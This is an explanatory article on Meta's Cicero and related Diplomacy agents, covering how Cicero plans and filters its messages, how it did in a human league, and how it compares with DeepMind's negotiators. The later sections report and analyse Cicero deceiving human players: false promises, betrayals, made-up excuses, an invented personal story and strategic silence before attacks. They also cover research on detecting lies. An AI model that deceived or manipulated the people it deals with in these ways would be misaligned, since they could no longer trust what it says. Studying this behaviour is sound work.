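Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High in games where the seven players were drawn at random from a pool of Meta's agents and the agent under test. Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, against 13% for DORA, 9% for FPPI-2, 7% for SearchBot and 6% for DeepMind's imitation network, each with a standard error of one point. The pool suited Diplodocus because five of the eight regular members also used piKL. Diplodocus's newer type of network also explains some of the gap, since an agent much like SearchBot but with that type of network scored 14%.

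Bakhtin and colleagues describe DeepMind's agent as weaker than agents that search during play, but its result here is no worse than SearchBot's. Other tests suggest that the difference depends on the opponents. Against six Alberts, SearchBot scored 69.3% in 25 games, almost the same as FPPI-2. Against DipNets, it scored about 50%, far more than FPPI-2's 20.4%. The comparison is rough because Meta and DeepMind scored unfinished games differently. SearchBot probably did better against DipNets because its blueprint was trained on many of the same human games as DipNet, so it could predict DipNet's moves.

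DeepMind never tested FPPI-2 against people, so nobody knows whether it would have done as badly as DORA or nearly as well as BRBot. DeepMind's negotiators use networks from the same project and have played only against other agents, so their performance against people is also unknown. A contract that fixes every order would settle which of two allies attacks and which supports, but allies under a peace contract have to rely on convention.

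## Cicero: Meta's agent that negotiates in English

Diplodocus could play well with people, but only in games without talk. Cicero plays the standard version of Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. Meta announced it in *CICERO* (2022) on 22 November, two weeks before DeepMind published its negotiators. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, started on the project in 2019 and thought then that success would take a decade, according to *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, an article from the research institute USC ICT.

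Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero has two main parts. A planning program, which extends the piKL search used in Diplodocus, chooses the moves, and a language model then writes messages to suit them. An intent connects the two parts. It consists of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to.

### One turn, step by step

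Suppose Cicero is playing Austria. It has offered Italy an alliance if Italy supports an Austrian move into Bohemia, and Italy has asked for support into Bulgaria in return. Cicero now goes through these steps:

1. **Predict.** A network that imitates people reads the board, the recent moves and Cicero's conversations, and estimates which orders each player is likely to write.
2. **Plan.** piKL shifts these predictions towards moves that would benefit the player making them. Cicero then looks for the orders that do best against the result.
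3. **Choose an intent.** Cicero combines its own planned orders with orders it would like Italy to write. Here, Austria moves from Vienna to Bohemia and the Italian army in Tyrolia supports it.
4. **Write.** The language model receives the board, the conversation and the intent, and writes several possible replies.
5. **Filter.** Other programs discard replies that make no sense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.
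6. **Send and replan.** Cicero sends one of the remaining replies, in this case agreeing to support the Italian move into Bulgaria. It makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and when time runs out it plays the latest one.

Cicero had to do all this quickly because it played in a league with five-minute negotiations. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, so Meta ran each of the six conversations on a separate machine and used another machine to update the orders.

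Cicero also has to decide whom to write to. A network learned this from human games, but the average player writes too little. The top 5% of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average. Meta therefore added rules that made Cicero write more often. For example, Cicero tried to contact every player at the start of each turn for the first two game years.

### Teaching a language model to follow a plan

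The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. It learned first from internet text, then from almost 13 million messages in 40,408 Diplomacy games on webdiplomacy.net. Training on these messages alone would have taught it to write like a Diplomacy player, but not to write messages that suit a particular plan. To learn that, it needed messages paired with the plans behind them, but the website had recorded only the messages and the final moves.

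A player's final moves are poor labels for the intent behind their messages. If Germany promised France to stay out of Burgundy and then attacked it, labeling the promise with the attack would teach the model to write peaceful messages when it planned to attack. Honest messages can also be mislabeled, because players may change their plans later in the conversation.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, the intent model, to work out from a conversation what the players were agreeing to do. They left turns in which a player had probably lied out of its training data. They used a language model to estimate how likely someone was to start the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

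The intent model then labelled every message in the full collection. Its input was the conversation up to that message, followed by two invented messages in which both players said they had entered their orders, so it treated the message as the end of the discussion. Germany's false promise would now be labelled with a peaceful move, since that is what an honest player would have meant by it. The language model could therefore learn to match its words to its intent even from the lies in the collection.

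The basic intent model found the right orders 77% of the time on 194 messages the researchers labelled by hand. Starting from a network already trained on Diplomacy conversation raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and leaving out the suspected lies raised it to 97%.

Two expert players, both co-authors, then judged messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the language model had written them. The table shows the share of messages that passed each test before any filtering.

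| | Conversation only | With the board | With the board and intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the position | 61.9% | 84.1% | 87.3% |
| Fits the plan | 76.2% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Notably good | 20.6% | 29.4% | 37.3% |

Intents mainly helped the messages fit the plan. About one message in eight still did not fit the position.

### Predicting players who talk

An imitation network that reads messages is easy to fool. In one test position, the network gave a 94% probability to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead, although England had agreed to nothing, and the network gave the move to Belgium a probability of 85%. People usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the network had learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both.

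piKL protects Cicero from this because it also considers what each move is worth. A message can make a move look more natural, but if the move is bad for England, the search lowers its probability again.

The conversations are private, which complicates the predictions. If Cicero is playing Italy and plans an attack on France with Germany, its prediction for France should not assume that France knows about the plan. Cicero therefore runs a separate search for each of the other players, using only its own conversation with that player.

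Predicting each player's moves separately misses the coordination between other players, as it did in DeepMind's FPPI-1. If England and Germany have privately agreed that one will attack Belgium with the other's support, Cicero cannot tell which one will attack. It gives each of the four combinations of attacking and supporting a probability of 25%, including the two that make no sense, where both attack or both support.

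To correct this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions and gives each one the weight

*w* = (probability of the combination) / (product of the separate probabilities).

Both probabilities come from a network that has learned which moves players tend to make together. In the Belgium example, it gives each sensible combination a probability of 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.50 / (0.50 × 0.50) = 2. The other combinations get a weight of zero. Cicero then plans against the two ways the attack could happen.

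The value network does not take messages as input. It learned from self-play without conversation, because simulating conversation in every training game would have taken too much computation. As in Diplodocus, a penalty kept play close to that of humans. Human players coordinate many of their moves by talking, so the network could learn some effects of conversation from the moves alone.

### An offer, a refusal and a trick

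Bakhtin and colleagues use a position in which Cicero plays France to show how its planning responds to conversation. France's units are fighting England's, and both countries would benefit from stopping. Cicero suggests that England attack Russia while France deals with Italy. The researchers tried three replies from England.

In one example, England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero, playing France, moves its fleet back to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It moves its fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.

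If England instead refuses, writing that it can't trust France after fighting it all game, Cicero predicts an English attack with a probability of about 90%. It keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh with the fleet.

In the last version, England promises to leave the Channel if France moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium. This would leave Kiel and Holland open to an English attack. Cicero sends its fleet back to the North Atlantic but keeps the armies where they are.

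England's request makes the army moves more likely in Cicero's imitation network, but the search finds that they would leave France too exposed. Cicero does not try to work out whether England is lying, so it would respond the same way if the request were honest.

### The message filters

The language model often writes messages with mistakes, and one absurd message can make Cicero lose an ally. It can also lead to more absurd messages, because the model imitates the style of its earlier messages. Cicero therefore checks every message before sending it.

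The nonsense filter consists of 16 networks trained to tell real human messages from damaged ones. To make the damaged messages, the researchers swapped the names of places and countries, or blanked out words and had a weaker language model fill the gaps. Some of the networks specialised in detecting wrong numbers or misplaced negatives. If any of the 16 rates a message as too likely to be damaged, Cicero discards it.

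Together, the filters caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set of 362 messages. In the league games, they rejected 53% of the language model's messages. Since only 96 of the 362 test messages were nonsense, many of the rejected messages were probably fine. Rejecting a good message does little harm as long as the model can write another. Filtering could leave only short, bland messages, but on the test set it reduced the median length by just 7%.

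Another filter is meant to remove messages that contradict the intent. It estimates how likely Cicero's planned orders would seem to a reader before and after the message, and discards the message if they become clearly less likely. Experts had found 20 contradictions among 1,013 messages from earlier games. The filter caught 13 of them (65%), but it also rejected about 24% of the other messages, or around 240. Only about one in twenty rejected messages was a real contradiction.

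The value filter is meant to remove messages that harm Cicero's plan by revealing it. If Cicero is playing France and intends to attack Munich, a message that follows this intent might tell Germany about the attack. Cicero compares eight possible messages by predicting how Germany would respond to each and estimating how well the attack would then do. It might expect a score of 0.15 after a message that mentions Munich and 0.18 after a question about Austria. If the best and worst scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero removes the three worst messages and picks one of the others at random.

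The researchers set these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. In a test on 127 situations, experts compared a message the filter accepted with one it rejected. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time. This is better than chance, but the program and the experts still often disagreed about which message was wiser.

Simpler rules block insults, repetition and subjects that Cicero knows nothing about, such as previous games or a player's time zone.

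### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game. The games ended after game year 1908 and used Meta's usual scoring, which is based on the square of each player's number of supply centres.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so a high score for Cicero lowers the average of the other six players. Cicero's average was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

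Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 participants who played at least five. Nine people had higher averages, but six of them had played only once. The best regular player averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league. These results place it among the strong players in this league, but don't establish that it can beat the best players in the world.

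Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents during a game that one of the players was a program, although the website informs its users that it takes part in AI research. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they worried that people would treat a player differently if they knew it was a program. In earlier games without talk, some players had tried to identify the agent to attack it. After the experiment, Meta told all participants about Cicero and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

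No messages during the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing a program. In a chat after one game, a player said they suspected one of Cicero's accounts, but the other players did not follow up. Bakhtin and colleagues think the short turns helped Cicero go undetected, because people also make mistakes when they are in a hurry.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later ran 24 games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) in which people knew that some opponents were programs. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the other places. Players guessed which opponents were programs, and the researchers scored them with an F-score, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of programs that players found. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end.

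Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero cannot pass as a person once people know to look for it. But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so if the score measures how well players picked out Cicero, someone who called every opponent a program would also have scored about 0.8. The rise in the score over the game is better evidence that people were learning to recognise Cicero.

Cicero won 20 of these 24 games. This was also partly because many of the players were copies of Cicero, which would have won about 14 games if people and programs had been equally strong.

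### How much the talking helped

Cicero might have done well in the league because it planned good moves, regardless of its messages. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this by taking positions from the league games and calculating the orders Cicero would have written before any talk that turn. They counted the support orders to or from other players that matched a move the other player made.

| Orders | Matching supports per game |
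|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1.6 |
| Cicero before talking | 2.1 |
| Cicero after talking | 2.6 |
| Human opponents | 3.5 |

Talking improved Cicero's coordination by about a quarter, but people still coordinated better.

Results from games between programs are less clear. Playing against six agents that imitate people, Cicero scored 32.0%, and a version that sent no messages scored 13.7%. But a version without intents scored 35.5%, and one without the nonsense filters scored 35.8%. Both sent more messages than Cicero, and the number of messages seemed to matter much more than their content. Another version of Cicero that sent more messages scored 50.4%.

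Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the imitation agents had learned to associate many friendly messages with friendly behaviour, so Cicero could win them over by writing more. This did not work on Cicero itself, and the talkative version scored only 15.7% against six ordinary copies. These games are therefore weak evidence of how useful the intents and filters are with people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could talk. Those three sent either their normal messages, only the messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. The kind of message made no significant difference to how many supply centres they ended up with. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres, while sending the best kind of message instead of random ones added 0.2.

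In the games with people, the researchers also measured persuasion by recording every player's planned orders before the talking began, then counting how often someone changed them to follow a suggestion. People changed another person's orders with 21.1% of their suggestions, and Cicero did so with 10.9%. Some players may have resisted suggestions they suspected came from a program. Even so, this fits the results on support orders. Cicero could coordinate with people through conversation, but its moves contributed more to its success than its persuasion did.

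### Comparison with DeepMind's negotiators

Meta and DeepMind both added negotiation to agents that could already play without talking, but they simplified different parts of the problem.

| | DeepMind's negotiators | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Form of agreement | Formal contract | Conversation in English |
| What holds players to it | The program, or sanctions by the victim | Nothing in the rules |
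| Main test partners | Other agents | People |
| Choice of deal | Mostly the Nash bargaining solution | Planning against predicted moves |

A formal contract has an exact meaning. If Germany signs a peace contract, DeepMind's agent sets the probability of a German attack to zero. Cicero has to work out from a conversation what Germany has offered, and its prediction remains uncertain even after a clear agreement. In the example with England, it still allowed a 15% chance that the fleet would not withdraw as promised. This makes Cicero harder to exploit than DeepMind's honest negotiators, which never doubted a contract, but it also means Cicero can't be sure of getting the help it has arranged.

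Unlike DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents, Cicero has no separate rule for punishing players who lie to it or break their promises. Its imitation network takes earlier messages and recent moves as input, so it can predict that a betrayed player will be hostile.

Its own words bind Cicero only weakly. When it chooses its orders, it picks the ones with the highest value of

*u* + 0.003 × log τ,

where *u* is the expected score and τ is the probability that a person in its position would choose those orders after the same conversations. Suppose its conversation with Germany makes an attack on Munich a hundred times less likely than the support it has promised. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the attack has to be worth 0.003 × 4.6, or about 1.4 percentage points, more than the support. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator would attack for any gain at all, and its honest negotiators would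 not attack for any gain. Whether this makes Cicero an honest player is a matter of dispute.

The agents also choose their deals differently. Suppose the three contracts from the Nash bargaining example are plans that differ only in what Germany does. Without a deal, France has a 0.15 chance of winning and Germany has a 0.10 chance.

| Plan | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.14 |
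| C | 0.25 | 0.09 |

DeepMind's agent offers plan B, whereas Cicero first settles on its own orders. It then considers German orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely ones, according to both its piKL forecast and a network that imitates what people discuss. It proposes whichever of these orders are best for France.

Suppose people discuss and choose the three German moves equally often, and piKL's λ, which sets how closely players follow human habit, is 0.01. Plan A is exp(−0.02/0.01), or 0.14, times as likely as plan B, so it passes. Plan C is exp(−0.05/0.01), or 0.007, times as likely as plan B, so it fails. Cicero proposes plan A, which is better for France than the balanced plan B. Its actual forecasts mix six values of λ, mostly between 0.001 and 0.3, to allow for players who follow habit even when another move would serve them better. With this mixture, plan C might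 also pass, although it would leave Germany worse off than no deal.

Cicero has no rule for a fair division. It considers its partner's interests only as far as they affect what the partner is likely to do. This approach may work with people because they can make counter-offers, which change Cicero's predictions. In DeepMind's Propose-Choose protocol, each agent can make only one offer to each partner per turn, so a lopsided offer is more likely to end in no deal.

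The choice of partners also affected training. Cicero needed human messages to learn language and a penalty on unusual moves to keep its play compatible with human habits. Kramár and colleagues note that their agents have no such penalty, and they list the lack of natural language as a limitation of their work. Nobody has played the two systems against each other, and the systems don't share a way of communicating, so there is no direct evidence about which one bargains better.

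### What Cicero could not do

Cicero sometimes contradicted itself despite the filters. In a test game as Austria, it asked Italy to move a unit to Venice. Later it wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice", and the Italian player, one of the researchers, reminded it that it had suggested the move. Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer negotiations to be harder for Cicero, because people then discuss their plans in more detail.

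Intents also limited how deliberately Cicero could use language, because an intent contains only the moves of two players. The language model might happen to write a question or explain a move, but Cicero couldn't plan to ask Germany about Austria to get useful information, or to reveal a secret to win someone's trust. The researchers considered intents that covered other players' moves or the tone of a message, but decided against them because they would have been harder to label in the human games and harder for the planning program to choose.

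Cicero's main limitation as a negotiator was that it judged its messages only by their effect on the current turn. The intents did include some later moves, but these came from a network that imitates people, not from Cicero's own planning. It had no model of how its words would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. If a promise to Germany would help this turn but lose Germany's trust five turns later, Cicero's planning could not weigh the gain against the loss. DeepMind's Conditional Deviators had the same weakness.

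Later systems have at least tracked relationships explicitly. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), general language models play the full game and keep notes rating every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

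## Did Cicero lie?

Cicero did well in a game where people often lie. Its developers, Bakhtin and colleagues, wrote that they had controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The press picked up the claim in articles such as Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagreed. They read transcripts of Cicero's games for *AI Deception* and found broken promises, betrayed allies and false excuses. They called Cicero "an expert liar". When the journal Patterns published the paper in May 2024, Park told Courthouse News that the team had found "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players".

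Meta answered that its models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to a news report reposted on the blog Prophecy Update (2024). This may be a reason to worry less about deception by Cicero, but it doesn't address whether Cicero deceived anyone. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, had defended Cicero more directly in a 2022 tweet, reported in the LessWrong essay *We need to talk about Cicero*. He wrote that Cicero's messages correspond to what it currently plans to do, but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

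### Four ways to mislead a player

Suppose Cicero is playing France and moves an army into Burgundy, to Germany's surprise. Cicero could have misled Germany in four ways:

- It promised to stay out of Burgundy when it was already planning to move in.
- It promised to stay out and planned to do so, but changed its plan afterwards.
- It promised nothing, and stopped writing or changed the subject before the move.
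- Its language model made a mistake, such as writing "Belgium" when the plan was to enter Burgundy.

Cicero's design worked against contradictions and mistakes. It allowed changes of plan, and it encouraged silence.

Cicero wrote its messages to match a plan, but the filter meant to remove those that didn't was imperfect. In a test, the filter let through about 760 messages, just under 1% of which contradicted the plan. At that rate, about 50 of the 5,277 messages in Cicero's league games would have contradicted its plan, slightly more than one per game. This estimate is rough because the test messages came from an earlier version of Cicero.

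The filter may also have let through false promises before the most surprising attacks. It uses a network that predicts people's moves, and discards a message if the message lowers the network's probability for Cicero's planned orders by more than 0.005. Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to attack Munich after a long, friendly conversation with Germany, and the network gives those orders a probability of 0.004. A promise to leave Munich alone could lower the probability to zero, and the drop would still be too small for the filter to discard the message. This assumes that the program subtracts one probability from the other, which the description suggests but doesn't state.

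The value filter discarded messages that would hurt Cicero's plan, so it tended to keep lies that helped the plan. For example, if Cicero was playing France and planned to attack Munich, a promise of peace would give Germany a reason to leave Munich open. The contradiction filter was meant to remove such messages.

Cicero could also break promises that matched its plan when it made them. It replans whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise can be out of date within seconds. Its earlier messages make it slightly less likely to attack, but nothing requires it to warn Germany that the plan has changed. The value filter makes a warning less likely, because it would help Germany defend itself.

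*We need to talk about Cicero* explains why this matters with an example about housemates. Suppose someone agrees to share a flat with you and then gets a dream job in another town. They have only changed their mind if they tell you right away, but saying nothing for weeks while you turn down other flats is much harder to excuse. Lewis's defence covers the moment Cicero makes a promise, but not the time between the change of plan and the attack, when the other player still relies on the promise.

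Cicero did not always have a single current plan. Its six conversations ran on separate machines, and a new message from Germany did not interrupt the machine writing to England, which could therefore be using a slightly older plan. As a result, Cicero could make incompatible promises to England and Germany at almost the same time, each matching the plan on the machine that wrote it. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

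### Silence before an attack

Bakhtin and colleagues were open about wanting Cicero to keep secrets. They compared Diplomacy to rock-paper-scissors, where a player about to play rock shouldn't announce it. They had also found that the language model was less reliable when Cicero planned something hostile, because people rarely describe such plans honestly, so the training data contained few examples.

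Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, says in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that Cicero generally didn't lie about what it was doing, but stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them or do something else they would dislike. In those cases, Cicero produced several honest messages, but the filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt its position. Cicero also sometimes stopped replying when an ally turned down its plan and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

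This doesn't quite match the published description of the value filter, which removes only the worst three of eight messages. The other filters may explain the difference. If Cicero plans to attack Munich, the contradiction filter should remove friendly promises and the value filter should remove warnings. The nonsense filters also reject about half of all messages, so Cicero may sometimes have had nothing left to send.

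The rules for starting conversations probably contributed too. After the first two game years, Cicero still had a rule to write to players it planned to cooperate with, for example by supporting their units or attacking a common enemy, but it had no such rule for players it planned to attack. A human opponent who noticed this could have treated an unusual silence as a warning.

Cicero often gave an excuse on the next turn. Zijlstra recalls messages like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", after which Cicero claimed it would otherwise have changed its orders. He suspects the language model learned this from people, who often say such things after a silence. Players often forgave Cicero and kept working with it, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them repeatedly.

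The excuse is the clearest case of a false statement that helped Cicero, and the checks on Cicero's honesty were not built to catch it. An intent contains planned moves, so the contradiction filter can compare a message with what Cicero is about to do, but not with its reasons for a move on the last turn. Calling the excuse a mistake by the language model explains its origin but understates its effect, because it regularly repaired the damage from moves that Cicero had not disclosed.

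### The disputed games

The most serious accusation in *AI Deception* concerns a game in which Cicero played France. After discussing with Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, Cicero agreed to support England there. It then told Germany to go ahead, adding that "England thinks I'm supporting him". Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack with Germany when it made its promise to England.

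The order of the messages is strong evidence that Cicero misled England, but it doesn't establish what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. Cicero might have planned to help Germany all along, in which case its promise contradicted the plan and the filter missed the contradiction. It might have briefly switched to supporting England, then switched back. Or the machines writing to the two players might have been using different plans. The transcript shows the messages and the final orders, but not the intent behind each message, which we would need to distinguish these explanations.

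Cicero's language model could read all of its conversations, including the promise to England, so it could describe England's mistaken belief to Germany even if no part of Cicero had planned to cause it. The remark therefore isn't necessarily a confession, though it sounds like one. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that Cicero could technically have changed its mind several times, but considers this an absurd way to think about deception. In the essay's view, what matters is that Cicero's words and moves together looked deceptive and caused another player to lose out.

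In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. This seems more like a change of plan than a lie, but it also shows a problem with Cicero's long-term promises. An agreement to demilitarise a border usually lasts for several turns, while Cicero planned only its moves for the current one. It could therefore write a fluent long-term promise without planning either to keep it or to break it.

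In a third case, Cicero was playing Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then attack Austria. Its planning program predicts other players' moves, so it may have expected a Russian attack. But the language model doesn't receive those predictions when it writes, so even if the explanation was true, the model had made it up from the board and the conversation.

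In the last case, Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. People chat about their personal lives during games, and Bakhtin and colleagues knew that this led the language model to invent details about its own. To reduce this, they blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet". The list blocked only ten of the 1,330 unfiltered messages in a sample, and it evidently had gaps.

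Park and colleagues suggest that the girlfriend story may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. If so, it supported a false impression that Meta's researchers had created on purpose, since the players didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. For the study's purposes, this was the most widespread deception in the games.

These cases show that Cicero misled people in several ways, but not how often, because Park and colleagues chose striking examples. Bakhtin and colleagues had acknowledged that Cicero occasionally contradicted its plans, though they didn't report the betrayals. It is fair to call Cicero "largely honest" if that means most of its messages matched its plans when it sent them, but misleading if it means other players could rely on what it told them.

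A liar has to believe that the statement is false, so whether Cicero lied depends partly on what counts as a belief. Cicero's current plan is the closest thing it has to a belief about its next move, so a message that contradicts that plan is the closest thing to a lie. By this standard, Cicero probably lied occasionally, when its filter failed. It misled people more broadly through silence, excuses and promises it dropped, which count as deception under definitions based on effects rather than intention.

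### Lies, suspicion and persuasion in 24 games

The missing numbers come from Wongkamjan and colleagues' 24 games, in which people knew that some of the other players were copies of Cicero. People labelled each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. They could label anything they considered deceptive as a lie, including hedging about an alliance.

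Cicero couldn't label its own messages, so the researchers also counted broken commitments. A program translated each message into a formal description of the moves it promised, then compared those moves with the sender's final orders. If Germany agreed to move to Sweden but attacked Norway instead, that counted as a broken commitment, whatever Germany had intended when it agreed.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments | Share |
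|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero. The table supports this if we compare individual messages. But Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person did, so each copy of Cicero broke almost as many commitments per game (1.3) as each person did (1.4).

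The counts are also unreliable. Experts checked a sample of 4,792 messages, of which the program had flagged 39 as broken commitments. Only 20 of those flags were correct, and the program had missed another eight cases. Its precision (the share of flagged messages that were correct) was 51%, and its recall (the share of real cases it found) was 71%. False alarms probably inflate Cicero's total more, because Cicero sends more messages that the program can misclassify. In one example, Italy promised to retreat if it lost Serbia, and the program recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia.

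A broken commitment also isn't necessarily a lie, because a player can make a sincere promise and then change their mind. In one game, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. The person playing France agreed, labelled the answer as true, and then moved to Burgundy. The count of broken commitments can't separate such cases from deliberate lies, for people or for Cicero.

In four games that experts reviewed, human players had labelled 75 of their own messages as lies, and the experts identified only three of these. The experts also flagged 13 messages that the senders had not labelled as lies. Many lies in Diplomacy are about friendship and long-term intentions, so comparing promised moves with actual moves doesn't reveal them.

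People admitted to 318 lies in 7,395 messages, or 4.3%. They lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero (273 lies) and 2.0% of their messages to each other (45 lies). Wongkamjan and colleagues instead report 3.7% and 0.6%, because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. That makes people look six times as dishonest with Cicero, partly because they sent it more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

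People were also more suspicious of Cicero, labelling 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the programs.

This suspicion isn't good evidence that Cicero lied more, because the players were very poor at recognising lies. They suspected 162 messages from other people, but only five of those were among the 45 actual lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies. The players may have distrusted Cicero because they knew they were playing against programs, because it contradicted itself, or because it dropped plans without telling them. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

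The results on persuasion also give little support to Cicero's reputation as a master manipulator. People and Cicero both tried to change another player's orders in about 8% of their messages, but Cicero persuaded people only about half as often as other people did. Cicero itself adopted only 8.6% of people's suggestions. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero does well because it knows which moves to make, and that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

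This doesn't contradict the examples in *AI Deception*. Cicero's betrayals could harm its victims even if it was less persuasive than a person on average, because a player can lose several supply centres by believing one promise at the wrong moment.

### Predicting betrayal and detecting lies

Researchers studied deception between human Diplomacy players long before Cicero. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), Niculae, Kumar and colleagues compared alliances that lasted with alliances that ended in betrayal. In lasting alliances, the two players' messages to each other were fairly balanced. A sudden shift in the balance of positive sentiment, politeness or talk about future plans signalled a coming betrayal, even when the victim seemed unaware of it.

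These signs might be less useful against Cicero. A person who has decided to betray an ally may write differently for several turns beforehand. Cicero doesn't plan betrayals that far ahead, so there is no plan for its earlier messages to reveal. Zijlstra's account suggests watching for silence instead.

In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues studied single messages rather than whole relationships. They collected 17,289 messages from human games, with labels from both the sender and the receiver. Wongkamjan and colleagues later adapted this method for their games with Cicero. The two labels distinguish lies that the receiver believed, lies that the receiver saw through, and true messages that the receiver distrusted. A model that used the conversation so far and the balance of power between the players predicted lies nearly as well as the players did. Players rarely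 spotted lies in the games with Cicero, so human performance is not a very demanding standard.

Wongkamjan and colleagues went on to develop a method that also considers what each player stands to gain, in *Should I Trust You?* (2025). They wanted to help people recognise offers that are too good to be true. The method has three main steps:

1. Extract the proposed agreement from the conversation and translate it into formal moves.
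2. Use the value functions of Diplomacy agents, which estimate how well each player is doing, to compare what the players would gain or lose from the proposal.
3. Combine these estimates with features of the text to judge whether the message is deceptive.

Suppose Germany offers to support a French army from Burgundy into Belgium. France would gain a supply centre, but its army would no longer be protecting Paris. The table gives invented estimates of each player's chance of winning.

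| What happens | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Both keep the agreement | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| France keeps it, Germany attacks | 0.08 | 0.22 |

France would gain five percentage points from the offer if Germany kept its word, but Germany would gain only one point by helping and seven by attacking. An attack would leave France much worse off than no agreement. France therefore has reason to be suspicious even if the message is friendly. If attacking would instead leave Germany with 0.14, the same message would be much easier to believe.

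DeepMind's Conditional Deviator does a similar calculation before it breaks a contract, but here the potential victim does it. Honest players could often profit from betrayal too, so a large gain from cheating doesn't prove that Germany is lying, and the text of the message still matters.

Wongkamjan and colleagues report that their method detects human deception with high precision, whereas a comparison large language model flagged many true messages as deceptive. High precision is hard to achieve in Diplomacy because most messages are honest. Their earlier program for detecting broken commitments wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of messages without one, but broken commitments were so rare that almost half of the messages it flagged were false alarms. Players would soon stop trusting a tool if half of its warnings were wrong.

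Even with high precision, such a tool may miss much of the deception, because it can estimate who would gain from a proposal only if it can translate the proposal into moves. In one game, a person playing Italy deceived Cicero, which was playing Turkey, by saying they were open to working together against Austria. The message named no province or unit, so there were no particular moves to evaluate. The method also has nothing to evaluate when a player attacks without saying anything first, as Cicero often did.

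## Language models as Diplomacy players

Cicero learned how players talk from almost 13 million Diplomacy messages and used a separate program to choose its moves. General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can now play Press Diplomacy without any training for the game. The same model writes both the messages and the orders, so researchers can prompt it for its plans and compare its stated plans with its promises.

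An early test changed the scoring to reward peace. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), Mukobi and colleagues let players keep fewer units than they had supply centres, and gave them one point a year for each centre above their number of units. A player with six centres and two armies earns four points that year, but would earn none with six armies. The game ends on a fixed date without a winner, and each player tries to collect points.

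Unlike in the standard game, all seven players can gain at once if they disarm together, but a player who disarms alone invites an attack. Agents built on the best language models of 2023 reached high total scores, but opponents could exploit them. Opponents could also exploit DeepMind's honest negotiators.

Other researchers trained language models specifically for Diplomacy. *Richelieu* (2024) used self-play. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a model to choose orders one unit at a time, as DipNet does. In No-press games, where players can't negotiate, the model outperformed Cicero with about 1.5% as much training data.

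### Putting the board into words

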